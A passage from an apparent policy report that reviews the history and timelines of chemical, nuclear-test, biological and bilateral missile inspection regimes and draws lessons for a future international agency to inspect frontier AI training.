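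The system has worked on a large scale. By June 2014, the OPCW had conducted more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries, according to the American Chemical Society, and its inspectors had visited more than 2,000 of over 5,000 declared industrial sites. In the early years, inspectors spent most of their effort on weapons, and industry accounted for only 16% of their working days in 1998.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI would be harder to inspect in this way. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or develop a cyberweapon. The chemical inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work because the weapons have changed little, whereas AI inspectors would have to keep revising theirs.

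### A challenge inspection from request to report

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, sets a deadline for almost every step of an inspection. The accusing government sends its request to the Executive Council and the director-general at the same time. The request must name the country to be inspected, the point of entry and the suspected breach, and include the information behind the suspicion. The government can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires 31 of its 41 members to vote against it, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote to go ahead.

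The host gets at least 12 hours' notice. Once the inspectors land, it can object to the boundary that the accuser drew around the site and propose another that includes all of the original area. Whether or not the two sides agree, the host must bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours of its arrival in the country. They can keep negotiating there for up to 72 hours, and if they still disagree, the host's boundary stands.

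Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording all vehicles that leave the site, to make it harder to remove evidence during these talks. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they watch the exits themselves and can check departing vehicles, though not people or private cars. They can also sample air, soil and waste water just outside the perimeter.

The host must let inspectors in within 108 hours of their landing. With the 12 hours' notice, the host can have five days between learning the location and admitting anyone, although the chairman of the talks expected 48 hours to be normal. Five days may not be enough to clean a nerve agent plant, because traces persist, but an AI developer could stop a training run and delete the records within minutes, without moving anything out by road. An AI treaty with these deadlines would therefore also need equipment that recorded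 activity in the data centre before any challenge.

The team has 84 consecutive hours inside, unless the host agrees to more. It should start with the least intrusive methods. In a sensitive complex, the host may limit inspectors to a share of the buildings, which they pick at random, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room. A preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the team's return to headquarters, and the final report within 30 days of the end of the inspection. The host sees a draft of the final report within the first 20 days and can ask the OPCW to remove secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The council then considers whether the host has broken the treaty and whether the accuser has abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser has, it may have to pay some of the cost.

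The OPCW can meet these deadlines only if it can assemble a team quickly. At a 2002 workshop, Tucker and 27 other experts worked through a hypothetical case in which the United States requested a challenge inspection of a chemical complex of about 700 acres. The inspection required 30 inspectors, but the two airlines flying there had only 20 free seats a day between them, and no charter aircraft was available. The OPCW also had no separate budget for challenge inspections, so one large inspection would have meant fewer routine visits that year.

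### Why no government has asked for one

In more than 29 years, no member has requested a challenge inspection. Deterrence may be part of the reason. States may obey because inspectors could arrive at any time, and some may well have abandoned a weapons programme for this reason without anyone knowing. But if deterrence were the whole reason, there should have been few serious suspicions, and there have been plenty. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) recounts that Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

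Many disputes went through other channels. Under Article IX, a member can ask the council to obtain an explanation from another member, which has ten days to reply. The OPCW's staff can offer technical help or carry out a fact-finding mission, and the director-general can open an investigation into serious allegations of chemical weapons use. Investigation teams can deploy in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) concludes that these methods worked well until the attacks in Syria.

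Other channels are a good substitute for challenge inspections when a government has made an honest mistake or when the victim controls the evidence. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, for example, Britain asked OPCW experts to analyse samples collected there. The analysis could identify the poison but could not give inspectors access to a Russian laboratory. These channels therefore explain why governments did not need challenge inspections in many ordinary cases, but not why they went without them in the most serious ones.

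In those cases a challenge is risky for the accuser. Tucker lists political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory request. In the workshop's imaginary case, the evidence included an intercepted telephone call, which a real government might be very reluctant to reveal. Inspectors were also unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled shells, so a guilty state could appear innocent after an inspection. An accuser may also expect little to happen even if inspectors find something. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, yet Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, reports no official OPCW investigation. After an attack in Syria in 2018, a coalition led by the United States launched air strikes within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons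 Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection.

The risk to the accuser best explains why no government requested a challenge inspection in the serious cases, and that risk grows the longer the inspections go unused. In January 2002 John Bolton, a senior American official, complained that some members wrongly treated challenge inspections as an abuse of power. No request followed, and the first government to make one will have to justify departing from almost three decades of practice. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns of computing automatically trigger an AI inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. If states could agree on the trigger, this would remove the main weakness of the chemical system.

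### Four years of preparation

In Paris, the signatories had set up a preparatory commission, which first met in The Hague in February 1993. To give the commission time to work, the treaty was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. Hungary was the 65th to ratify, on 31 October 1996, and the treaty took effect on 29 April 1997, so the commission had more than four years.

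By the time the treaty took effect, its Preparatory Commission had filled 175 staff posts with people from 50 countries, equipped a laboratory and put 148 trainee inspectors through most of a six-month course. OPCW inspectors made their first visits within weeks, in June 1997. Without this preparation, recruiting and training inspectors could easily have delayed those visits by a year.

The commission was less successful where governments had to agree. Its final report listed 63 paragraphs of unresolved issues, including how dilute a chemical had to be before a company could leave it out of a declaration. Russian, Iranian and Pakistani officials, including a division director, had to step down because only citizens of member states could work for the OPCW and their countries had not yet ratified the treaty. The commission had also assumed that Russia and the United States would mostly inspect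 each other's weapons under their 1990 agreement. The two countries never brought that agreement into force, and the OPCW started with too few inspectors. An AI preparatory commission that counted on the United States and China to inspect each other would take the same risk.

### American conditions

President Clinton submitted the treaty to the Senate in November 1993. The Senate did not approve ratification until 24 April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, and the United States became a member four days before the treaty took effect. Because the treaty prohibits reservations to its articles, the senators attached 28 conditions addressed to their own government. One required officials to obtain a warrant if a company refused entry, either an administrative warrant for a routine inspection or a criminal warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection. Another required the president to certify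 that no sample taken in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad.

Congress put the ban on exporting samples into law in 1998. The same act allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.

The warrant rule is compatible with the treaty, which requires a host to give the greatest access its constitution allows. The rule could still cause trouble, because the evidence for a challenge may be intelligence that the accuser will not show to an American judge. The presidential veto is much harder to reconcile with a duty to admit inspectors. Using it would probably put the country in breach, and its existence alone makes it awkward for Washington to demand access elsewhere. The ban on exporting samples means that foreign governments must accept an analysis done in the United States. Congress could also ban the export of logs or model weights from an American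 data centre.

American companies were also late to join the system. Congress did not pass the necessary law until 1998, and the government then needed time to apply it. Two years after the treaty took effect, the United States still had not declared its civilian chemical industry, so inspectors could not visit it. Inspectors were already making repeat visits to foreign competitors, whose governments resented this enough that the OPCW reserved most of its 1999 Schedule 2 inspection budget for countries that had not yet declared Schedule 2 plants. Kenyon expected the first inspection of American industry in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect.

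The organisation still depends heavily on American money. In November 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues, and that it might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

### How long each stage took

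| Years counted from | To agreed text (September 1992) | To entry into force (April 1997) | To first inspection (June 1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva working group, March 1980 | 12.5 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| American draft, April 1984 | 8.4 | 13.0 | 13.1 |
| Soviet acceptance of challenge inspection, August 1987 | 5.1 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Agreed text, September 1992 | | 4.7 | 4.8 |

If talks on an AI agency began at the end of 2026 and took as long to lead to an inspection as the chemical weapons talks that began in 1980, the first inspection would come in early 2044. Counting from 1984 is fairer, because negotiators didn't have a mandate to write a treaty or a full draft to work on until then, and would put the first inspection in early 2040. Even if the United States and China both accepted mandatory inspections today, as the Soviet Union did in 1987, the first inspection would come in late 2036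 on the same timetable.

The last row of the table is the most discouraging for anyone hoping for an agency by the end of 2031. Even if an AI treaty's text were already finished, its first inspection would come in about October 2031 at the chemical weapons treaty's pace.

Some of that time was avoidable. If 65 states had ratified the chemical treaty by mid-1994, it could have entered into force in January 1995, and inspectors could have started work about two and a half years after the text was ready. On that faster schedule, governments would have until mid-2029 to agree on an AI treaty. The chemical negotiators needed twice that long after they had apparently settled their hardest dispute.

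## Two attempts that stalled: the nuclear test ban and the biological weapons protocol

A forecast based only on the IAEA and the OPCW, which both carry out inspections, would be too optimistic, because governments have also tried to create inspection rights for nuclear tests and biological weapons, and neither attempt has led to a binding inspection. The test-ban treaty has had an agreed text since 1996 but has never entered into force. Negotiations on the biological weapons protocol collapsed in 2001, before governments had agreed on a text.

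### A test ban agreed in under three years

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. Talks began at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in January 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text just over two and a half years later, on 10 September 1996. At that speed, AI talks that opened at the end of 2026 would produce a treaty text by late summer 2029.

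The negotiators could build on years of earlier work, though. The conference had set up a test ban body in 1982 and then argued for years about its mandate, according to the UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty*. Government scientists had been working in Geneva since the 1970s on ways to detect tests, so the delegations did not have to invent a monitoring network. China and France also kept testing during the talks, and they had less to lose from a ban once they had the data they wanted.

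### How 44 countries got a veto

The hardest question at the end of the talks was which countries had to ratify the treaty before it took effect. Johnson (2009), who campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace and then reported on the talks from Geneva, describes the bargaining in *Unfinished Business*. She thinks the negotiators made a serious mistake.

Britain, China and Russia wanted the treaty to wait for the five declared nuclear powers and also for India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a simple number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered joined. Most delegations preferred either a number or a list with some way around it. Applying the main proposals to the ratifications that governments have actually made since then gives a rough idea of what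 was at stake:

| Rule proposed | Proposed by | Result with actual ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states, or any 60 | Japan (30), Australia and Indonesia (60) | In force by 2001 |
| 40 states, including the five declared nuclear powers | Sweden | Not in force |
| 65 states, including all with nuclear reactors or research programmes | Russia | Not in force |
| A conference could waive the list after two years, if the five had ratified | United States | Not in force |
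| A list of monitoring hosts, but any 75 states could start after five years | The chairman, June 1996 | Probably in force since 2002 |
| All 44 listed states | Final text | Not in force |

The table suggests that the length of the list was not the main problem, because a rule that required only the United States and China to ratify would also have kept the treaty out of force for thirty years. Governments might have behaved differently under another rule, though, and China or Russia might have refused to sign. An AI treaty that required only the United States and China to ratify would avoid dozens of unnecessary vetoes but keep the two most likely to be used.

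In May 1996 the chairman, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, produced a first draft of the list, naming the 37 countries that would host a main seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory for the monitoring network. He meant it as a placeholder, but Russia promptly declared the provision final, and India threatened to withdraw its stations from the network. On 20 June Ramaker suggested letting 75 ratifying states start without the others after five years, but Britain, China, Russia and Pakistan rejected the idea. Six days later India withdrew its stations. At a summit in late June, President Clinton persuaded the British prime minister, John Major, to be more flexible, but Britain's new instructions reached Geneva too late to matter.

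By then Ramaker had settled on a different formula, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty* explains. The list consisted of states that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session, and had a power or research reactor recorded by the IAEA. The conference had admitted Israel and other new members one day earlier, so the formula covered all eight countries that Britain, China and Russia had in mind. The participation requirement excluded Yugoslavia, whose legal status was in dispute. Most of the other 36 countries were included because a list of eight would have looked discriminatory.

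India had already said it would not sign. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and it saw the entry-into-force rule as an attempt at coercion. In August it blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. This got around India's veto over adoption, but the treaty still could not enter into force until India ratified it. George Perkovich, an American analyst of South Asia's nuclear politics, had warned in June that making the treaty depend on India was "self defeating" if India was unlikely to join.

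The rule may not have been necessary. Johnson reports that a former American official recalled Moscow privately suggesting a treaty among the five nuclear powers alone, which other countries could join later. If the recollection is accurate, Russia could have accepted a looser rule, and Ramaker gave way to a demand that was partly a bargaining position. AI negotiators will probably hear similar demands from governments that refuse to be bound until a rival is, and they will find it just as hard to tell which demands are firm.

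### Nine missing ratifications

Clinton signed the treaty on the day it opened, 24 September 1996, and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held it up for two years. Senate leaders then scheduled a vote at less than two weeks' notice, and on 13 October 1999 the treaty lost 48 to 51, short of the 67 votes it needed. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads.

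Inspections alone do not explain the test ban's defeat, because the Senate had approved the chemical weapons treaty two and a half years earlier even though it sent foreign inspectors into American factories. The United States had already decided to give up chemical weapons, but many senators wanted to keep the option of testing nuclear ones. Senators would probably judge an AI treaty the same way, caring at least as much about what American companies had to stop doing as about who could inspect them. No president has brought the test ban back for another vote.

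At the time of the Senate vote, 26 of the 44 listed states had ratified, going by the dates in CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Ten more followed, the last of them Indonesia in February 2012, but the total has since fallen. In October 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suggested that Russia should match the American position, and parliament voted to withdraw Russia's 2000 ratification. Putin signed the law on 2 November. Russia remains a signatory and still hosts monitoring stations, but its reversal exposed a further weakness of requiring ratification by a long list of states, since some can withdraw before the last ones ratify.

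That leaves 35 ratifications out of 44. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Almost all other countries support the treaty, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported in September that a 179th country had recently ratified. The Russian government blames the United States for the deadlock. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that both countries threatened in late 2025 to start testing again. Even the treaty's supporters called the prospect of entry into force "unclear" in the *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) of the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT.

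### What the preparatory commission built anyway

The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and its staff started work in Vienna the following March. The commission, which uses the future organisation's initials, CTBTO, has been preparing for thirty years. At the end of 2025 it had 325 staff, and its budget that year was about $139 million, well above the OPCW's.

Most of the money has gone into a network that detects explosions. Seismic stations pick up shock waves in the ground, underwater microphones monitor the oceans, infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations and 14 of 16 laboratories. Analysts at a centre in Vienna process the stations' data and send the results to the signatories.

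The network has detected all of North Korea's declared tests, according to a CTBTO (2026) fact sheet. The first test, in October 2006, was small, and the network was only about 60% complete, but 20 stations still picked it up.

Governments could build all this without a treaty in force because each host country agreed to its own stations. Detecting a test also requires no help from the country under suspicion, since shock waves from a North Korean test reach instruments in other countries. An AI commission without a treaty could learn far less about a country that stayed out, because satellites can show a large data centre and its power supply but not what the chips are computing.

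Inspections cannot begin until the test ban treaty enters into force, because only a party to a treaty in force can request one and the executive council that would have to approve it does not yet exist. Even then, approval would be harder to get than for a chemical challenge inspection. At least 30 of the council's 51 members would have to vote in favor, so an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. China had made this threshold a condition of signing, and the United States gave way in the last weeks of the talks.

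The commission holds practice inspections instead. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) described a six-week exercise that began in October, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. Surrogate inspectors searched part of the Namibian desert for signs of an imaginary explosion. It was the third exercise on this scale, after those in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. The inspection division has only 33 staff, compared with 181 for the stations and the data centre. Signatories are still working on a draft of the inspection manual.

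President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret nuclear testing, which both deny. A very small explosion may leave a seismic signal too weak or ambiguous to show whether a test took place. Trained inspectors could search the site for radioactive gas, but no one has the authority to send them.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has been in force since 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council.

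The Soviet Union was a founding member of the convention but ran a vast secret biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of it, employed more than 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Western governments learned the programme's scale only when two of its senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992.

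In September 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to study whether verification was scientifically possible. The experts met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, including declarations, satellite surveillance and on-site sampling. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but some combinations could be useful. A special conference in September 1994 set up a second group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The group began work in January 1995 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat who later ran the test-ban commission.

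After six years Tóth had a text full of disputed passages. In March 2001 he circulated a complete draft with his own compromises, much as von Wagner had done for chemical weapons in 1992. The draft would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, many vaccine plants and some work with dangerous agents. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, although the host would have decided how much the visitors saw. The organisation could also have investigated suspected breaches.

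In July more than 50 countries spoke in favour of finishing the talks on this basis. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States could not support the draft and that no amendment would make it acceptable. The group's talks ended the following month without agreement on a report. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the convention's review conference had to suspend its work for a year.

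### The American objections

Mahley's first objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. He said it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". A weapons programme needs little space, and the equipment used to grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. The Pentagon had recently demonstrated the difficulty of detection by having a small germ plant built in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment.

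Supporters of the draft, including the governments of the European Union, replied that inspectors did not have to find every secret laboratory for the protocol to be useful. A state that cheated would have to keep weapons work away from declared sites, file false declarations and risk an investigation, which is harder than breaking a treaty with no checks. Supporters also complained, with some justification, that American negotiators had spent years weakening the proposed visits, which the US government then dismissed as inadequate.

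The second objection concerned biodefence. The United States had the largest programme in the world, and its officials feared that declarations and visits would show an enemy which agents American forces could not detect or treat. The draft's supporters answered that members could describe such programmes without revealing their weak points, and already did so in voluntary annual reports. Secrecy can also arouse suspicion. In September 2001 the press reported that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. The US government called the work defensive, but it would have been very alarmed to find Iran doing the same.

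The third objection came from industry. PhRMA, the trade association of American drug companies, could accept investigations of specific suspicions but opposed routine or random visits. A company's production strain and its growing conditions may be worth more than the plant, and a few stolen cells can be enough to grow the strain elsewhere. Companies also worried that the public would take any visit as a sign of guilt. They had some experience with visits, because Russian officials had toured Pfizer sites in 1994 under an arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States that later broke down.

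The supporters had the better evidence on whether visits would expose commercial secrets. Britain and several other countries had run practice visits at their own biological plants and found that managed access could protect those secrets. The draft also gave hosts more control than the chemical treaty does, but that control made the visits less likely to find anything. Any change that eased the American worry about detection would have worsened the one about secrets, and vice versa, so a government with both worries was unlikely to accept any version.

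The Americans were probably right that a determined state could have hidden a programme from Tóth's inspectors, but that does not mean members were better off without inspections. Twenty-five years later they still have none, and the convention's permanent support unit, set up in 2006, had three full-time staff when Wasil and colleagues described it.

### Talks since 2022

In December 2022 the members agreed to formally discuss verification for the first time since 2001. They set up a working group, open to all members, with compliance and verification as one of its seven subjects. They asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and in any case before the next review conference, due by 2027.

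The working group decides by consensus. In December 2024 it failed to agree on a package that would have created one body to review new science and another to support co-operation, both much easier to negotiate than inspections. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he gave few details. By the end of 2025 the group had still not agreed what verification would involve, after spending about as long on discussion as the test-ban negotiators needed to write a whole treaty.

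### How closely AI resembles biology

The biological weapons protocol looks like a discouraging precedent for AI. In both biology and AI, the same work can serve peaceful or hostile ends, and much of it happens in private companies. The most valuable thing on site is also easy to copy, whether it is a production strain or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The resemblance is weakest in the training of frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that training takes huge, visible and expensive sites, and that rules could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three firms, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear export list has 6 to 59 makers. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much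 as a city of a million people. An operation that large could not be hidden the way a small biological weapons lab could, so Mahley's point about undeclared sites has much less force here.

The comparison with biological weapons applies again once a model exists, because copying, adapting and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. An agency that tried to police every dangerous use would have as many possible sites to monitor as a biological inspectorate. Belfield also accepts that the case for inspecting large sites would weaken if developers found much more efficient algorithms or learned to spread training across many locations. An AI treaty limited to the largest training runs would avoid most of the problem that biological inspectors face, though perhaps only for some years.

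Either the United States or China could stop an AI agency by staying out, much as the United States stopped the biological weapons protocol in 2001. The other governments could in principle have finished the protocol without the United States, as others had done with the landmine treaty in 1997. They did not try, partly because the group worked by consensus and partly because a system without the largest biotechnology industry seemed hardly worth having.

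The Bush administration rejected the protocol because it expected to expose its own secrets and learn little about anyone else's. Governments might judge AI inspections differently if inspectors could reliably find a rival's large training runs, because each government would then get something valuable in return for opening its own data centres. If inspectors could not, nearly all the objections in Mahley's speech would apply to AI inspections too.

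## Inspections agreed between two rivals: missile treaties and the Argentine-Brazilian nuclear agency

Much of the delay in the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties came from the number of governments that had to agree. Binding inspections can begin far sooner when only two governments are involved. American and Soviet inspectors were inside each other's missile bases less than seven months after their leaders signed a treaty in December 1987, whereas OPCW inspectors made their first visit almost five years after the text of the chemical weapons treaty was ready. But a treaty between two countries leaves out all the others, and it usually doesn't create an agency.

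### Six years to a missile treaty

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach most Western European capitals. In December 1979 NATO decided to offer talks while preparing to station 572 American missiles in Europe. The talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. President Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own in the same class. Most analysts thought Moscow would never agree, and *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) suggests that some of the plan's supporters in Washington liked it for that reason.

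The Soviet government was counting on protests in Western Europe to keep the American missiles out. The protests failed, and when the first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. It came back in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power.

Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military and thought that reform at home required better relations with the West. He dropped the Soviet demand for compensation for British and French nuclear weapons, agreed to separate the missile treaty from the dispute over American missile defences, and in July 1987 offered to scrap the SS-20s in Asia as well as those in Europe. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

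Bohlen and colleagues doubt that Gorbachev's predecessors would have signed such a treaty, or that Gorbachev would have if the American missiles had not already been in Europe. They think it helped that both countries kept large arsenals of longer-range nuclear weapons, so neither would be helpless if the other cheated. Countries may have no such protection under an AI agreement. A government that expects the first country with a far more capable model to gain a lasting advantage could not risk missing even one violation, and it would want stronger inspections than the missile treaty had.

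### Why Moscow let inspectors in

The United States had been proposing on-site inspections for more than thirty years, and Soviet governments had nearly always refused to allow them on their territory. The first real change came in Stockholm in September 1986, when 35 states agreed that four-person teams could inspect one another's large military exercises, with no right of refusal. Only five such inspections took place in 1987, but Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, later called the agreement a "historical threshold", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nitze on INF Terminology*.

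In March 1987 the United States proposed missile inspections at any time and place. The Soviet side surprised the Americans by accepting, and in April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a system that went further than Washington was prepared to go. This account comes from declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington. On 23 April Soviet negotiators proposed a draft treaty with on-site inspections. The Americans then had to narrow their own proposal because of legal and security objections to letting Soviet inspectors go anywhere in the United States. They also narrowed their inspection proposal in the chemical weapons talks a few years later.

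Bohlen and colleagues give the Soviet side less credit, describing negotiators who said they favoured verification but offered few concrete ideas and often tried to weaken American ones. Both accounts can be true if Gorbachev made sweeping offers and his delegation then haggled over the details. In either case, the Soviet government abandoned a position it had held for decades soon after its leader decided that he wanted a treaty. When the Soviet delegation left the talks in 1983, observers had little reason to expect inspections by 1988. An American or Chinese refusal to accept AI inspectors today is therefore weak evidence about what either government would accept in 2030.

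### Votkinsk, Magna and the yearly quotas

The treaty almost failed over a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains. Workers there assembled both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that it allowed, and the first stages of the two were practically identical. The Soviet side disclosed this only in the last weeks of the talks. The negotiators agreed to let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant and watch its gates and perimeter day and night. The inspectors could not go inside, but from March 1990 they could examine cargo with an X-ray system.

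The Soviet Union demanded the same right and received it at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, although that plant posed no comparable problem. China would probably insist on equal treatment too, so an AI treaty might have to open American sites that inspectors had no technical reason to visit. Gate monitoring would be less useful for AI because a trained model can leave a data centre through a cable, whereas a missile has to leave a factory by road or rail.

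The treaty gave each country five kinds of inspection:

| Inspection | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers at every listed site | Once, within a 60-day period |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles | Three years |
| Closeout | Confirm that a site had stopped all banned activity | Within 60 days of notice |
| Short-notice | Look for banned missiles at active or former sites | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years |
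| Gate monitoring | Watch what left one plant in each country | At least 3 years, at most 13 |

The quotas allowed each side 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years. Inspectors could visit only the kinds of site the treaty specified, so a government that suspected a secret missile store elsewhere could not demand to see it. To detect such stores, it relied on its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with these means, all in two-party treaties. An AI treaty on this model would leave the search for hidden data centres to each side's intelligence services.

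### An inspectorate in five months

The United States had no inspectors when it signed the INF Treaty. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), an official history, a military task force of ten people began planning on 1 December 1987, a week before the signing. Its leader recalled that it had "no money" and "no people for a new agency". The Defense Department formally created the On-Site Inspection Agency on 26 January 1988, and the agency's first 40 staff moved into a vacant office at the Coast Guard's headquarters two weeks later. Early estimates were that the agency would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

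The task force chose the Defense Department because it already employed 3.3 million people, compared with 188 at the government's arms control agency. Many of the recruits spoke Russian or had served in missile units. From mid-April they rehearsed inspections at 31 American missile sites in the United States and Europe. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May, it entered into force on 1 June, and the first American team landed in Moscow on 1 July, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspection Agency and INF Treaty Chronology*. By the end of August, American teams had inspected about 130 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams had carried out 31 inspections. Over three years, inspectors from the two countries watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles.

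An AI inspectorate could copy the planning and rehearsals, but it would struggle to recruit inspectors in the same way. The armed forces already employed people who understood missiles, whereas many of the people who can train a frontier model work for the companies that inspectors would visit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the annual pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 and that of senior frontier AI engineers at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million.

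### New START, 2009 to 2026

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was faster still, taking just under two years from the first meeting of negotiators to the first inspectors' arrival. The chief negotiators met in Rome on 24 April 2009, and their presidents signed the treaty on 8 April 2010. The Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) records, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. The first American inspectors arrived in Russia on 13 April, according to the U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011).

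The New START negotiators could build on more than twenty years of inspections between the two countries, and they reused parts of the 1991 START treaty. Even so, START expired in December 2009, before New START was ready, and for 16 months neither side could inspect the other's nuclear forces.

Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. On ten of them, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, provided the inspectors could still count them.

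Inspectors worked for only about nine of New START's fifteen years. Both governments agreed to halt inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. American officials detected no large Russian breach of the limits, but without inspections they could not confirm how many warheads Russia had deployed.

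New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally replied. American officials wanted a new agreement that would also address China's growing arsenal. The day after the treaty expired, China's disarmament ambassador said that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage", because Russia and the United States should make cuts first. China could make the same argument about AI chips if it has fewer of them than the United States.

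On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called this "useful but woefully insufficient" and noted that no arms control negotiations were under way. A week earlier, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing limits on AI in nuclear arsenals.

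### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil took much longer to agree, but they built an agency that has lasted. In the 1970s they were regional rivals with ambitious nuclear programmes, and both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since the early 1990s they have inspected each other through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's plants on behalf of a joint secretariat in Rio de Janeiro.

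The two countries took eleven years to reach that point. In 1980 their military presidents signed a nuclear co-operation agreement, which led to informal meetings between technical experts. Physics Today reports that the work sped up after elected governments returned, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney declared in 1985 that both programmes would be purely peaceful, and they later showed each other enrichment plants built in secret. By the time anyone proposed formal inspections, each side had a fair idea of what the other possessed.

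In November 1990 Argentina and Brazil agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material and on reciprocal inspections. They signed the treaty creating ABACC, their joint nuclear agency, in July 1991, and it took effect that December. According to ABACC's timeline, its headquarters opened and its first inspections took place during 1991 and 1992.

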